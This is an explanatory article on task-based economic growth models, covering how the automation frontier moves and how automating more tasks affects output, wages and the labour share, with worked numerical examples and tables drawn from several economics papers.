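# How Automating More Tasks Drives Output, Knowledge and Wages in Task-Based Growth Models

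## What is a task-based growth model, and what is the automation frontier?

A task-based growth model is a mathematical model of an economy in which output comes from many separate tasks, each done by people or machines. Economists use these models to study how output, wages and the split of income between workers and owners of capital change as machines take over more tasks. Capital here means durable things made to produce other things, such as tractors, factory buildings, computers and software. Automating a task means moving it from labour to capital. The automation frontier is the boundary between the tasks that capital does and the tasks that labour does. The share of tasks automated, m, is the fraction on capital's side of the frontier, from 0 to 1.

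Older growth models mostly calculate output, Y, from the total capital, K, and total labour, L, in the economy. But output also depends on which tasks the capital does. Suppose that growing wheat takes five tasks: tilling the soil, weeding, threshing (beating the grain loose from the stalks), repairing the equipment and deciding what to plant. Two farms each employ ten people and own $500,000 of equipment. One has spent all the money on very large tractors, so its workers still thresh by hand. The other has bought smaller tractors and a threshing machine. K and L are the same on both farms, but the one with the threshing machine will probably sell more grain, because larger tractors don't speed up threshing.

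A task model also clears up an old puzzle in growth economics about whether a better computer is like having more computers or like giving the worker more hours in the day. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that, in a task model, a better computer raises the productivity of capital in the tasks that computers do. It does not make anyone better at a task that uses only labour, though the pay of workers who do that task may still rise because the firm needs both tasks.

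### Which tasks go to capital

According to Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, the economist D. G. Champernowne built the first model of this kind in 1961. *Machines as Engines of Growth* names the historian H. J. Habakkuk (1962) as another forerunner. Later economists built on the model in Zeira (1998), *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, which studied inventions that reduce the labour a job needs but increase the capital it needs, and found that only countries with high productivity adopt them.

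Suppose a machine costs $150,000, and interest and wear come to 20 per cent of that a year, so using it costs $30,000 a year. In a rich country, where a worker doing the same job earns $50,000, the firm buys the machine. In a poor country, where the worker earns $10,000, the firm keeps the worker, even though it could buy the same machine. The rich country then becomes even more productive, and the gap between the two widens. Nakamura and Zeira also stress that more capital in some tasks makes labour more valuable in the remaining tasks, which raises wages and in turn makes more machines profitable.

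Jones and Tonetti write the rule in a more general form, in which people and machines can each be good at some tasks and bad at others. Let ψₖ(i) be the amount of task i that one unit of capital gets through in an hour, and ψₗ(i) the amount that one worker gets through. The wage is w, and the return to capital, r, is the price of using one unit of capital for the same hour. A unit of task i then costs r/ψₖ(i) with capital and w/ψₗ(i) with labour. The firm uses capital when

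r/ψₖ(i) ≤ w/ψₗ(i), or equivalently ψₖ(i)/ψₗ(i) ≥ r/w.

In the farm example, a worker costs $30 an hour and a machine costs $10 an hour. One unit of any task is the amount one person does in an hour, so ψₗ is 1 for every task.

| Task | Machine's work per hour (ψₖ) | Cost per unit by machine | Cost per unit by worker | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing | 20 | $0.50 | $30 | Capital |
| Tilling | 5 | $2 | $30 | Capital |
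| Weeding | 1/3 | $30 | $30 | Either |
| Repairing equipment | 1/5 | $50 | $30 | Labour |
| Deciding what to plant | 1/20 | $200 | $30 | Labour |

Weeding is the automation frontier. Formally, one lines up all the tasks from those where capital has the greatest advantage to those where it has the least, numbers them along a line from 0 to 1, and defines the frontier as the task m at which r/ψₖ(m) = w/ψₗ(m). Capital does everything to the left of m and labour everything to the right. (With only five tasks it is unclear whether m is 2/5 or 3/5. Economists avoid the problem by assuming a continuum of tasks, so that the marginal one takes up no room.)

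The weeding machine is three times slower than a person but still competes because each hour costs a third as much. In these models, a machine can take over a task that humans do better, provided it is cheap enough for what it does. Many changes can push the frontier to the right. The repair work goes to the machine if the wage rises to $60, the machine-hour falls to $5, or engineers improve the repair machine until it does half as much in an hour as a person. Real economies may have several such boundaries along the line. Jones and Tonetti allow for this but treat a single crossing as the standard case. They also assume that a task never moves back from capital to labour.

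In some models the limit is technical instead. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and technology sets a threshold. Capital and labour do tasks below the threshold equally well, but above it machine productivity, ψₖ, is zero, so only people can do the work. The cost rule still holds, since a machine with zero productivity is infinitely expensive, but the costs of using a machine and a person no longer have to be equal at the frontier. For example, a machine might do the last automated task for $10 when a person would charge $30, even though no machine can do the next task.

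This difference affects growth. If firms automate a task when a machine and a worker cost the same, they save nothing at first and gain only later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. If they have been waiting for the technology, they save as soon as each new task becomes feasible to automate.

### How the tasks add up to output

The cost rule settles who does each task. A second formula, the task aggregator, turns the finished tasks into output:

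Y = A · [ ∫₀¹ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di ]^(σ/(σ−1)), with y(i) = ψₖ(i)·k(i) + ψₗ(i)·l(i).

Here y(i) is the amount of task i done, k(i) and l(i) are the capital and labour used for it, and A is the general level of productivity. The capital across all tasks sums to K and the labour to L. The expression with the integral is an average over all the tasks, calculated by raising each y(i) to a power, averaging the results, and then undoing the power. Some versions also give important tasks more weight.

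The model's results depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which describes how far more threshing can make up for less tilling. If one task becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ per cent more of it relative to the other. σ does not measure how easily machines can replace people within a task. In any task that firms can automate, capital and labour are already perfect substitutes, which is why y(i) adds them together.

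Split the tasks into two equal halves, hold the output of one half at 1, set A to 1, and vary the output of the other half:

| Output of the other half | Total, σ = 0.5 | Total, σ = 1 | Total, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in half of all tasks almost doubles output, and even unlimited improvement in those tasks could not more than double it. The tasks that did not improve are weak links, which limit total output because the other tasks cannot replace them. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. With σ at 2, the same hundredfold improvement multiplies output by thirty, and the economy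 could still function, though poorly, with half the tasks undone.

The middle column is close to where the modern literature started. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter, Aghion, Jones and Jones reduce Zeira's model to its simplest form, in which σ equals 1. With tasks of equal weight, output is (up to a constant) Y = A·K^m·L^(1−m). If A grows at rate g and people invest a constant fraction of output, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1−m), because part of the extra output is invested in capital, which raises output again. If g is 1 per cent a year, output per worker grows at 1.5 per cent a year with a third of tasks automated, 2 per cent with half and 10 per cent with nine tenths. Capital's share of income equals m, so it rises as more tasks are automated.

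That is a problem because machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, yet growth rates and capital's share of income in the United States were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. Nakamura and Zeira list the vanishing labour share among the shortcomings of the 1998 model. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2018 version of the framework addresses this by having people invent new tasks for labour while machines take over the old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead set σ below 1.

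If the output of the automated tasks gets 10 per cent cheaper and σ is 0.5, buyers use about 5 per cent more of it, so they spend less on it in total and capital's share of income shrinks. If σ is 2, they use about 20 per cent more and spend more in total, so capital's share grows. When σ is below 1, moving a task to capital therefore raises capital's share, but accumulating capital lowers it, because the automated work becomes abundant and cheap while the human work stays scarce. When σ is above 1, both raise capital's share. Evidence on computers gives some support to the case below 1. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, during decades in which computing power grew enormously.

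The effect of automation on each factor also depends on σ. When a task is automated, a given amount of capital spreads over more tasks and a given amount of labour concentrates on fewer. Aghion and colleagues show that when σ is below 1, this is equivalent to making labour more productive and capital less productive. When σ is above 1, the reverse is true.

Nakamura and Zeira, however, need σ above 1, because in their model new tasks keep appearing and firms must want to adopt them. When σ is below 1, tasks are weak links, so a new task is one more thing that can hold production back, and firms would rather do without it. Some of this disagreement is over what counts as a task. Korinek and Suh define tasks as very small, unchanging steps, so they treat "prompt engineering" as a new combination of old tasks, such as deciding what output one wants, reading the result and judging it. Jones and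 Tonetti likewise count the ox-drawn plough and the satellite-guided tractor as new procedures for the ancient task of tilling. If tasks are defined this narrowly, σ below 1 seems the better assumption, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

### Capital, knowledge, wages and productivity

The capital stock, K, grows when people invest more than wears out. Its size limits how much work machines can do in the tasks they take over, because a tractor being used in one field can't be used in another at the same time.

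The knowledge stock, Q, is the sum of accumulated ideas that raise productivity. Unlike a tractor, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. Better ideas can raise ψₖ in particular tasks, which makes machines cheaper per unit of work and moves the frontier. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) combines the growth of such a stock with a task model.

In a competitive economy, the wage, w, equals what one more hour of labour adds to output. Restrepo (2024) explains in *Automation*, a survey of the field, that automation affects the wage in two opposite ways. It makes production cheaper, which raises the demand for labour (the productivity effect), but it also leaves the workers it displaces with fewer tasks to do (the displacement effect).

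The labour share, wL/Y, is the fraction of income that goes to workers. According to Jones and Tonetti, it averaged 65 per cent in American private business between 1950 and 2023. The wage and the labour share can move in opposite directions. If output doubles from 100 to 200 while total pay rises from 65 to 100 for the same hours of work, the wage rises by more than half but the labour share falls from 65 to 50 per cent.

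Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. Economists calculate its growth by taking output growth and subtracting the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income. If output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and hours worked by 1 per cent, and the income shares of capital and labour are 0.35 and 0.65, TFP growth is 3 − 1.05 − 0.65 = 1.3 per cent. TFP growth in the United States has averaged 1.2 per cent a year since 1950.

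### One frontier, many possible paths

Economists have used these few parts to model very different futures. In one case from Aghion and colleagues, capital takes over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. The automated share m approaches 1 but never reaches it, output grows at a steady rate, and labour keeps earning about two thirds of income even though people do almost none of the tasks. Korinek and Suh also start from a frontier that advances through a list of tasks with σ below 1. In their model, wages rise forever if enough hard tasks always remain, but collapse if machines reach the last one. If production also depends on a fixed resource such as minerals, output can stagnate. If automation speeds up innovation as well, output can accelerate towards a singularity.

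Tritsaris adds the costs of checking new knowledge and of being locked into old technology, which restrain growth that would otherwise be unbounded. Jones and Tonetti get both a mild acceleration and explosive growth, with infinite income in finite time, by changing only the numbers in a single model. The frontier moves forward in all these cases, so we cannot infer from its movement alone whether growth will last, level off or explode. That depends on whether the list of tasks ever ends, how fast people can build capital for the automated tasks, and how much automation helps people find new ideas.

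## What does automating more tasks do to output and wages if the amount of capital is fixed?

When a farm with a fixed amount of machinery automates another job, it has less machinery left for the jobs it has already automated. Korinek and Suh analyse this case before they allow investment in more machines. They hold capital, K, and labour, L, constant, keep σ below 1, and work out how output and the wage change as technology moves the automation frontier to the right.

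In their model, a unit of capital matches a worker in any task that technology can automate, and it moves freely between those tasks, as if a farmer could melt down a tractor and recast it as a threshing machine. An extra unit of capital adds least in the task that already has the most, so firms spread capital evenly over the automated tasks (K/m in each) and labour evenly over the rest (L/(1−m) in each). With these amounts in place of y(i), the task aggregator becomes

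Y = A · [ m·(K/m)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−m)·(L/(1−m))^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1)),

and collecting the powers of m and 1−m gives

Y = A · [ K^((σ−1)/σ)·m^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ)·(1−m)^(1/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1)).

### The threshold where labour stops being scarce

Differentiating this formula with respect to L gives the wage:

w = A^((σ−1)/σ) · (Y/L)^(1/σ) · (1−m)^(1/σ).

The return to capital, r, has the same form, with K in place of L and m in place of 1−m. Dividing one by the other gives

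w/r = [ (K/m) ÷ (L/(1−m)) ]^(1/σ).

The bracket compares the capital in each automated task with the labour in each human task. At first there is far more capital per task, so a worker costs more than a machine that does the same work, and firms keep every worker out of the automated tasks. As m rises, capital spreads over more tasks and labour crowds into fewer. The two amounts are equal when K/m = L/(1−m), which rearranges to

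m = K/(K+L).

If technology automates still more tasks and firms use only machines in all of them, each automated task gets less capital than each human task gets labour. Firms do better by moving some workers back to tasks that machines can also do, until every task gets K+L units of work from either workers or machines. Output is then A(K+L), and the wage and the return to capital both equal A. Workers and machines are interchangeable at the margin, so further automation has no effect. The threshold at which this happens depends only on the relative amounts of capital and labour, while σ affects how output and wages change as automation approaches it.

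### An example with three units of capital per worker

With K = 3, L = 1 and σ = 0.5, the output formula simplifies to Y = A/[m²/3 + (1−m)²], and the threshold is 3/4. Output, the wage and the return to capital in the table are multiples of A.

| Share automated (m) | Capital per automated task | Labour per human task | Output | Wage | Return to capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
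| 0 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 12 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 1.65 | 0.02 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 2.04 | 0.51 | 57% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 25% |

Output rises quickly and then levels off at 4. The wage peaks at m = 0.5, when output is 3, and then falls by more than half. Between m = 0.5 and m = 0.75, output rises by 1, but the total income of capital (r times 3) rises by 2.25, from 0.75 to 3. The owners of capital therefore receive the whole increase in output plus 1.25 that used to go to workers.

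The wage returns to its starting level, which is what a worker could produce without machines. It can't go lower in this model, because workers could always do every task by hand among themselves. This floor is very low, since even an economy that had lost all its tools would have the same one.

### Why the wage rises first and falls later

The wage formula contains only two things that automation changes, Y and 1−m. For a small increase in m, written dm,

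growth of w = (1/σ) · [ growth of Y − dm/(1−m) ].

The growth of Y is the productivity effect, and dm/(1−m), the proportion of their remaining tasks that workers lose, is the displacement effect. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, derive the same equation for an economy with many kinds of workers. The wage rises as long as output grows by a larger percentage than the list of human tasks shrinks. In the example, automating one more percentage point of all tasks has these effects:

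| Starting from m = | Output grows by | Human tasks shrink by | Wage changes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1.0% | +2.0% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 1.3% | +1.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.4% | 2.5% | −2.1% |
| Just under 0.75 | 0 | 4.0% | −8.0% |

The displacement effect grows as automation proceeds because each additional percentage point of all tasks is a larger share of the tasks workers still do. It is 1% of their tasks when they do all of them, and 4% when they do only a quarter.

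The productivity effect shrinks as more tasks are automated, because each one draws scarce capital away from tasks where it was already useful. The machines themselves work as well as before. When a quarter of tasks are automated (m = 0.25), labour costs 81 times as much as capital that does the same work, so automating one more task saves nearly its whole cost. Labour costs nine times as much at m = 0.5, four times as much at m = 0.6, and the same as capital at m = 0.75.

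Acemoglu and colleagues measure the saving from automating a task by

π = [ 1 − (cost by worker ÷ cost by machine)^(σ−1) ] / (1−σ),

where both costs are for one unit of the task. Automation then raises TFP by labour's share of income, times the proportion of human tasks automated, times π. With K and L fixed, all growth in output is growth in TFP. At m = 0.5 in the example, π is 1.33 and the three numbers multiply to 0.75 × 2% × 1.33 = 2%, as in the table. Comparing this with the displacement effect gives a short test for the fixed-capital economy: automation raises the wage only if the labour share times π is greater than 1.

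Economists call automation "so-so" when it has a small π, meaning that it displaces workers without making production much cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that "brilliant" automation technologies are not the ones that threaten labour. But in Korinek and Suh's model, technology of constant quality becomes so-so as the frontier advances, because there is too little capital for all the automated tasks.

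### A longer rise and a steeper fall

Korinek and Suh also work through a case with more capital and stronger weak links, where K is 10, L is 1 and σ is 0.2. The wage seems to grow exponentially until about 80 per cent of tasks are automated, and then falls by about 85 per cent. By their formula, it peaks near 6.8A with 82 per cent of tasks automated and returns to A, its level before any automation, when the share reaches the threshold of 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

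More capital and a lower σ both delay the wage peak. If σ is 0.5 and L is 1, the wage is highest when the share of tasks left to labour is √(L/(K+L)), which is 50 per cent with K at 3 and 30 per cent with K at 10. With K still at 10, lowering σ to 0.2 reduces that share to about 18 per cent. The wage then falls suddenly because, with σ this low, almost all income goes to whichever factor does the scarce tasks. Labour earns 91 per cent of income when 80 per cent of tasks are automated, but only 9 per cent at the threshold. Someone who saw only the first part of this path could easily conclude that automation always raises wages.

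The amount of capital also limits how much automation can raise output. Complete automation raises output to (K+L)/L times its starting level, which doubles it if K equals L, quadruples it in the first example and multiplies it by eleven in this one.

### If tasks are good substitutes

The hump in wages does not depend on σ being below 1. With K = 3 and σ = 2, automating only a quarter of tasks raises output to 3A, but the wage also peaks there, at 1.5A. It then falls to 1.37A at m = 0.5 and A at m = 0.75. With σ at 2, buyers switch to the cheaper work done by machines, whereas with σ at 0.5 they had to pay more for the human work needed alongside it. For any σ, the cost saving falls to zero at the threshold but the displacement effect does not, so the wage must be falling as the economy approaches the threshold.

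*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) instead studies an increase in the amount of AI capital. Its σ measures how easily that capital replaces labour in production as a whole, and the productivity and displacement effects balance when σ is about 3. More AI capital raises the wage when σ is below that level and lowers it when the capital can replace labour almost perfectly.

### If machines are better than people

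The equal-productivity assumption is the least realistic part of the model. A threshing machine gets through far more grain than a person, and software can check a million invoices overnight. If each unit of capital in the K = 3 example does ten times as much as a worker in every automated task, the effect is the same as having 30 units of the old capital. The threshold moves from 75 to 97 per cent of tasks. With three quarters of tasks automated, the wage is 9.5A, compared with A under equal productivity. It peaks at 10.8A when 82 per cent are automated, but then still falls to A, while each machine earns 10A. More productive machines therefore let wages rise over a wider range of automation and reach a higher peak, but they also make the final fall larger.

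If machines improve at tasks they already do, output rises and workers lose no tasks, so the wage rises. If machines are very good only at the tasks they are newly taking over, the wage may still fall. When σ is below 1, π can't exceed 1/(1−σ) even if the new machine costs nothing to use, because a free supply of one task does not make up for a shortage of others. The test above then implies that the wage can rise only if the labour share is greater than 1−σ. With σ at 0.5, labour must receive more than half of income. With σ at 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use, it must receive more than 70 per cent, but its average share in American private business has been 65 per cent. On those numbers, with capital fixed and existing machines no better than before, automating another task would lower the average wage however good the new technology was. This seriously limits the claim that only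 so-so automation is dangerous, though the result depends heavily on σ.

The final wage also changes if machines are better at some tasks than at others. Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, assumes that computers can do every kind of work but need different amounts of computing power to match one person at each. Once computers do some of every essential task, output is again a sum of machines and people, as in A(K+L), but each worker counts for as many units of computing power as it would take to replace them. Workers move to the task where they save the most computing power. If it takes one unit to match a person at bookkeeping and 50 to match the same person at plumbing, they become a plumber and earn the price of 50 units. A worker can therefore earn much more than a unit of capital, but the wage still stops growing because it depends on the cost of replacing them.

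Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, keep K and L fixed but let machines keep improving. Performing a task produces data on how to do it, and capital's productivity in that task rises with the accumulated data raised to a power η between 0 and 1. The wage formula has the same form as Korinek and Suh's, but firms automate a task when machines become cheap enough, so the frontier and the machines' productivity advance together. If σ is no greater than 1/η, machines eventually take over nearly all tasks, and the wage rises and then levels off, without the final collapse in Korinek and Suh's model.

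The wage levels off because it must match the cost of having a machine do the same work at the automation frontier. As machines improve, an hour of machine time earns more but also replaces more hours of labour, and in the long run these two changes cancel out.

If σ is greater than 1/η, and machines differ enough in how well they learn different tasks, the wage grows without limit. Farboodi and colleagues use an η of 0.2 in their illustrations, so σ has to be above 5. Capital then concentrates in the tasks that machines already do best, which generates more data on those tasks and attracts still more capital, while people keep the remaining tasks. This result holds only if data from one task is useless for others. It reverses the usual view of weak links, in which a low σ supports wages because human tasks are hard to replace. That view is right for a given set of machines, but over time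 a low σ also makes the economy do more of those human tasks, which produces the data that machines need to take them over.

### Which side of the peak are we on?

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, try to answer this with data from the United States for 1954 to 2019 and from eleven other rich countries since 1995. They prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale (where doubling both capital and labour doubles output), the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the ratio of capital to labour, K/L. They estimate that the labour share is above that level in all twelve countries, so that more automation would raise the average wage. For the United States, they find that a 1 per cent fall in the labour share raises the wage by 2.4 per cent, and that the falling share produced about 16 per cent of real wage growth over the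 period.

Their estimates of σ are much higher than 0.3, at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries together. These figures need not conflict with 0.3, because they measure how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy. Restrepo's survey shows that this elasticity is at least as large as the elasticity between tasks, since firms can also switch between workers and machines within tasks at the frontier.

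A bigger problem is the unit of capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, K = 3 means there are enough machines per worker to do the work of three people. Autor and Kausik measure capital per hour worked in dollars or euros, which in effect assumes that a dollar's worth of capital can do the work of an hour of labour. If they had used thousands of dollars, K/L would be a thousand times smaller and the answer could well be the opposite. I would not find these estimates reassuring until someone finds a better way to measure how much human work the capital stock could do.

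The evidence for the displacement effect is firmer. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, sex, age, race and country of birth, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by about 12 per cent relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person fell by about 8 per cent. The comparison can't measure the productivity effect, because that effect raises the pay of all groups together. For that effect, Restrepo cites a model-based estimate that automation has raised the general level of American wages by about 6 per cent since 1980.

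Korinek and Suh's model has a single kind of worker, and workers move at once to whatever tasks remain, so they all share the same gain or loss. But a displaced machinist may not be able to become a nurse, and can lose even while the average wage rises. According to Restrepo's survey, automation lowers a group's real wage only if its members cannot easily move to other work and the cost savings are small.

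That conclusion holds only if firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant price. In that case r does not rise, so the savings from automation cannot go to the owners of capital, and competition passes them on to workers. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the average wage then always rises, in proportion to the gain in TFP. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) likewise find that new technology raises average wages if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. In the K = 3 example, r rises from 0.25A to A during the second half of the path, which is why even workers who can move freely between tasks lose. If capital were unlimited, the wage with three quarters of tasks automated would be 16A.

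## What moves the automation frontier, and does it ever reach every task?

The fixed-capital wage curve gives the wage for each share of tasks automated, m, but doesn't show how fast m rises or whether it ever reaches 1. Economists have four main explanations of what moves m. Technology may improve independently of economic conditions, prices may make machines worth buying, work may generate the data that machines learn from, and new tasks may create other work for people. These explanations imply very different long-run outcomes, although the paths can look alike for decades.

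### Technology that advances on its own

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by difficulty, meaning the computation a machine needs to do them. An index, I, marks the hardest task that machines can do, and this index grows at a constant rate g whatever firms and workers do. They have in mind regularities such as Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years. The number of tasks that machines take over each year then depends on how tasks are distributed by difficulty. This ranking doesn't match what people find hard, since walking over rough ground takes a computer a great many more operations than adding two numbers, which takes only one.

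In one version, the scale has a long tail of ever harder tasks. The share of tasks harder than the frontier I, which are left to people, is 1−m = I^(−λ). If I grows at rate g, this share shrinks at rate λg, which is the automation rate, x. Under Moore's law, I grows tenfold in 6.6 years. With λ at 0.029, each tenfold increase moves 6.4 per cent of the remaining human tasks to machines, or about 1 per cent a year, the rate Korinek and Suh use for their "business-as-usual" scenario. They also report that the computation in leading AI systems has been doubling about every six months. If the frontier grew at that pace, the same λ would give an x of about 4 per cent a year.

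The other version caps the difficulty of human tasks at Iᵐᵃˣ. The share left to people is (1 − log I/log Iᵐᵃˣ)^β. With β at 1, steady technical progress automates the same number of tasks every year until none remain. Korinek and Suh start with people doing 39 per cent of tasks and assume that all of these are automated within either 20 years or 5, based on a 2023 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning. In the 20-year version, people lose about 2 percentage points of all tasks each year. That is 5 per cent of the tasks they still have in the first year, 10 per cent with ten years to go and half with two years to go. So x can rise sharply even if technical progress doesn't accelerate.

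The brain has finite computing capacity, so a finite amount of computation should be enough for any task a person can do. This is a good reason to think that task complexity has an upper bound, but a much weaker reason to expect machines to reach it soon, because people may have enough computation without knowing how to use it. A society may also reserve some work, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers, for people even when machines could do it. Korinek and Suh therefore also consider a mixture, in which machines take over a large block of tasks within a few years and a long tail of tasks remains.

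### Prices that make machines worth buying

Technology may make a task possible to automate long before a firm wants to automate it. Under the cost rule, the frontier sits at the task where a machine and a worker cost the same, r/ψₖ = w/ψₗ. It moves when either side changes, at the speed

dm/dt = [ (growth of ψₖ − growth of ψₗ) + (growth of w − growth of r) ] ÷ s,

where s measures how steeply capital's advantage falls from one task to the next. Better machines and dearer labour both push the frontier out, and it moves slowly if the next task is much harder for machines than the last.

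In the farm example, weeding was the task at the frontier. Suppose that machines improve by 3 per cent a year relative to people in every task, which is about the minimum gap that Jones and Tonetti estimate for past American growth. Suppose also that the wage rises by 2 per cent a year relative to the price of machine time. Machines then take over repairing equipment after about 10 years and deciding what to plant after about 38.

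Prices can also stop the frontier from advancing. In the fixed-capital example with three units of capital per worker, firms gain nothing by automating more than 75 per cent of tasks, even if machines can do all of them.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, add the cost of checking a machine's work. Computing power lowers the cost of automating a task, but checking takes human time. Suppose a lawyer charges $1,000 to draft a contract and $900 to check one thoroughly, and an AI system drafts it for $5. The client saves $95. Even a free draft would save only $5 more, so further progress in drafting hardly matters. Catalini and colleagues argue that the first AI products to spread widely, such as chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code, were those whose output people could check in seconds.

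But checking costs don't necessarily hold back the frontier, because firms can skip the checks. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push them to do this, since a firm keeps the savings from unchecked work while other people bear much of the risk. The measured share of tasks automated would then keep rising, but some of the output would be worth less than it seemed.

### Data that work itself produces

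AI systems learn largely from records of how people do things, and producing those records takes time. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, the productivity of machines in task i is

ψₖ(i) = f(i) · D(i)^η.

D(i) is the stock of data on the task, and f(i) accounts for some tasks being easier for machines to learn than others. The stock equals the data that existed at the start plus the total amount of the task that people and machines have done since. Data never wears out, but with η at 0.2, doubling a machine's productivity takes 32 times as much data.

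When tasks are weak links (σ below 1), the frontier cannot stop for good below 100 per cent. If it stopped at 80 per cent, for example, people would go on doing the other 20 per cent, so data on those tasks would pile up and machines' potential productivity in them would grow without limit. Machines would also keep improving at the tasks they already did, which would make their output abundant and capital cheap relative to labour. Eventually a machine would cost less than a person in the next task, and firms would switch. Farboodi and colleagues show by a similar argument that the frontier also keeps moving when σ is between 1 and 1/η.

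This doesn't depend on the exact formula for ψₖ, as long as enough data can raise machine productivity without limit in every task. If machine productivity has a ceiling in some tasks, the frontier can stop before reaching them, and people will still do them. Machines also need enough data before they can do a task at all. AI companies hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce training examples for tasks that machines cannot yet do. Farboodi and colleagues think this lack of initial data will be temporary, which seems more plausible for office work that leaves a written record than for skills that nobody writes down.

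The people doing the remaining human tasks are thus training their own replacements. Each worker and firm contributes too little data to affect the outcome, and everyone can use the data for free, so no one receives its full value. Catalini and colleagues describe experts who knowingly turn their experience into training data because they benefit from doing so, and call this the "Codifier's Curse". They also point out that automating junior work removes the practice through which people become experts, which would leave fewer people able to check the machines.

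#### Why data-driven automation slows down

With capital fixed, automation in this model eventually becomes very slow. Take the simplest case, in which all tasks are alike. Once machines do almost everything, the amount of each task done per year is about ψₖ·K, so D grows by f·K·D^η a year. Solving this makes D proportional to t^(1/(1−η)), where t is time, and ψₖ proportional to t^(η/(1−η)). For output in the human tasks to keep pace with the machines, labour has to concentrate on fewer tasks as ψₖ rises, which gives

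1−m proportional to t^(−η/(1−η)).

With η at 0.2 the exponent is −1/4, so the share of tasks left to people halves each time the elapsed time grows 16-fold. If people do 10 per cent of tasks after ten years, they do 5 per cent after 160 years and 2.5 per cent after 2,560. Machines can do those last tasks, but people remain cheaper. With η at 0.5, the share halves each time the elapsed time doubles, so the speed of automation depends heavily on how quickly the returns to data diminish.

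In the early years, however, the frontier moves at a nearly constant speed, because the data inherited from the past far exceeds what each year adds. An observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that every task would soon be automated. The slowdown also depends on capital staying fixed. When Farboodi and colleagues let people invest, the machines' growing output pays for more machines, which produce more data, and the frontier can reach the last task by a finite date.

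#### When data on one task helps with another

Data from bookkeeping may help a machine with tax returns, and data from tax returns may help it with legal advice. Farboodi and colleagues call an economy connected if data from any task can help machines with every other task, directly or through a chain like this one. In a connected economy, machines take over nearly all tasks in the long run, whatever the values of σ and η.

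Without such spillovers, a σ above 1/η can protect human work, and the frontier can even move backwards as people take tasks over again. Jones and Tonetti rule out this reversal by assumption. But most estimates of σ are far lower, and even weak links between tasks undo the result, so it gives little reason to expect human work to last.

Spillovers may also be uneven. Suppose data flows freely among a core of tasks, such as software tasks, but little of it reaches the rest of the economy. Machines then take over the core quickly while most people's work hardly changes. Farboodi and colleagues find that stronger links within the core can delay automation elsewhere, because capital becomes too valuable in the core to use anywhere else. In their formula, the productivity that machines need before firms use them outside the core is proportional to ψₖ in the core raised to the power (σ−1)/σ. A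 fourfold rise in the core's ψₖ doubles this threshold if σ is 2, but cuts it to a quarter if σ is 0.5. The delay therefore occurs only if tasks are good substitutes. If tasks are weak links, rapid progress in software makes capital cheap and brings automation elsewhere forward.

### New tasks for people

In all these models the list of tasks stays the same. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) let it change. Suppose tasks are numbered from oldest to newest and the economy uses tasks 1 to 100, with machines doing 1 to 40 and people doing 41 to 100. Over the next ten years, firms automate ten more tasks, inventors create tasks 101 to 110, and tasks 1 to 10 become obsolete. Machines now do tasks 11 to 50 and people do 51 to 110. If this continues, every task eventually passes from people to machines and then disappears, but the automated share m stays at 40 per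 cent.

Growth comes from people being more productive in newer tasks. If a worker gets 2 per cent more done in each new task than in the one before, and one new task arrives each year, output and the wage both grow by 2 per cent a year in the long run. The labour share stays constant as long as automation and task creation advance at the same speed, and falls if automation is faster.

Profits tend to keep automation and the creation of new tasks at the same pace, though nothing forces them to match. When automation outpaces new tasks, it raises productivity more than wages, so labour becomes cheap relative to what it produces. Replacing workers then saves less and inventing new uses for them earns more, so researchers move from automation to new tasks. When new tasks outpace automation, labour becomes expensive and researchers move back. If a research team can either automate two tasks a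 year or create one, steady growth requires two teams creating tasks for every team automating them.

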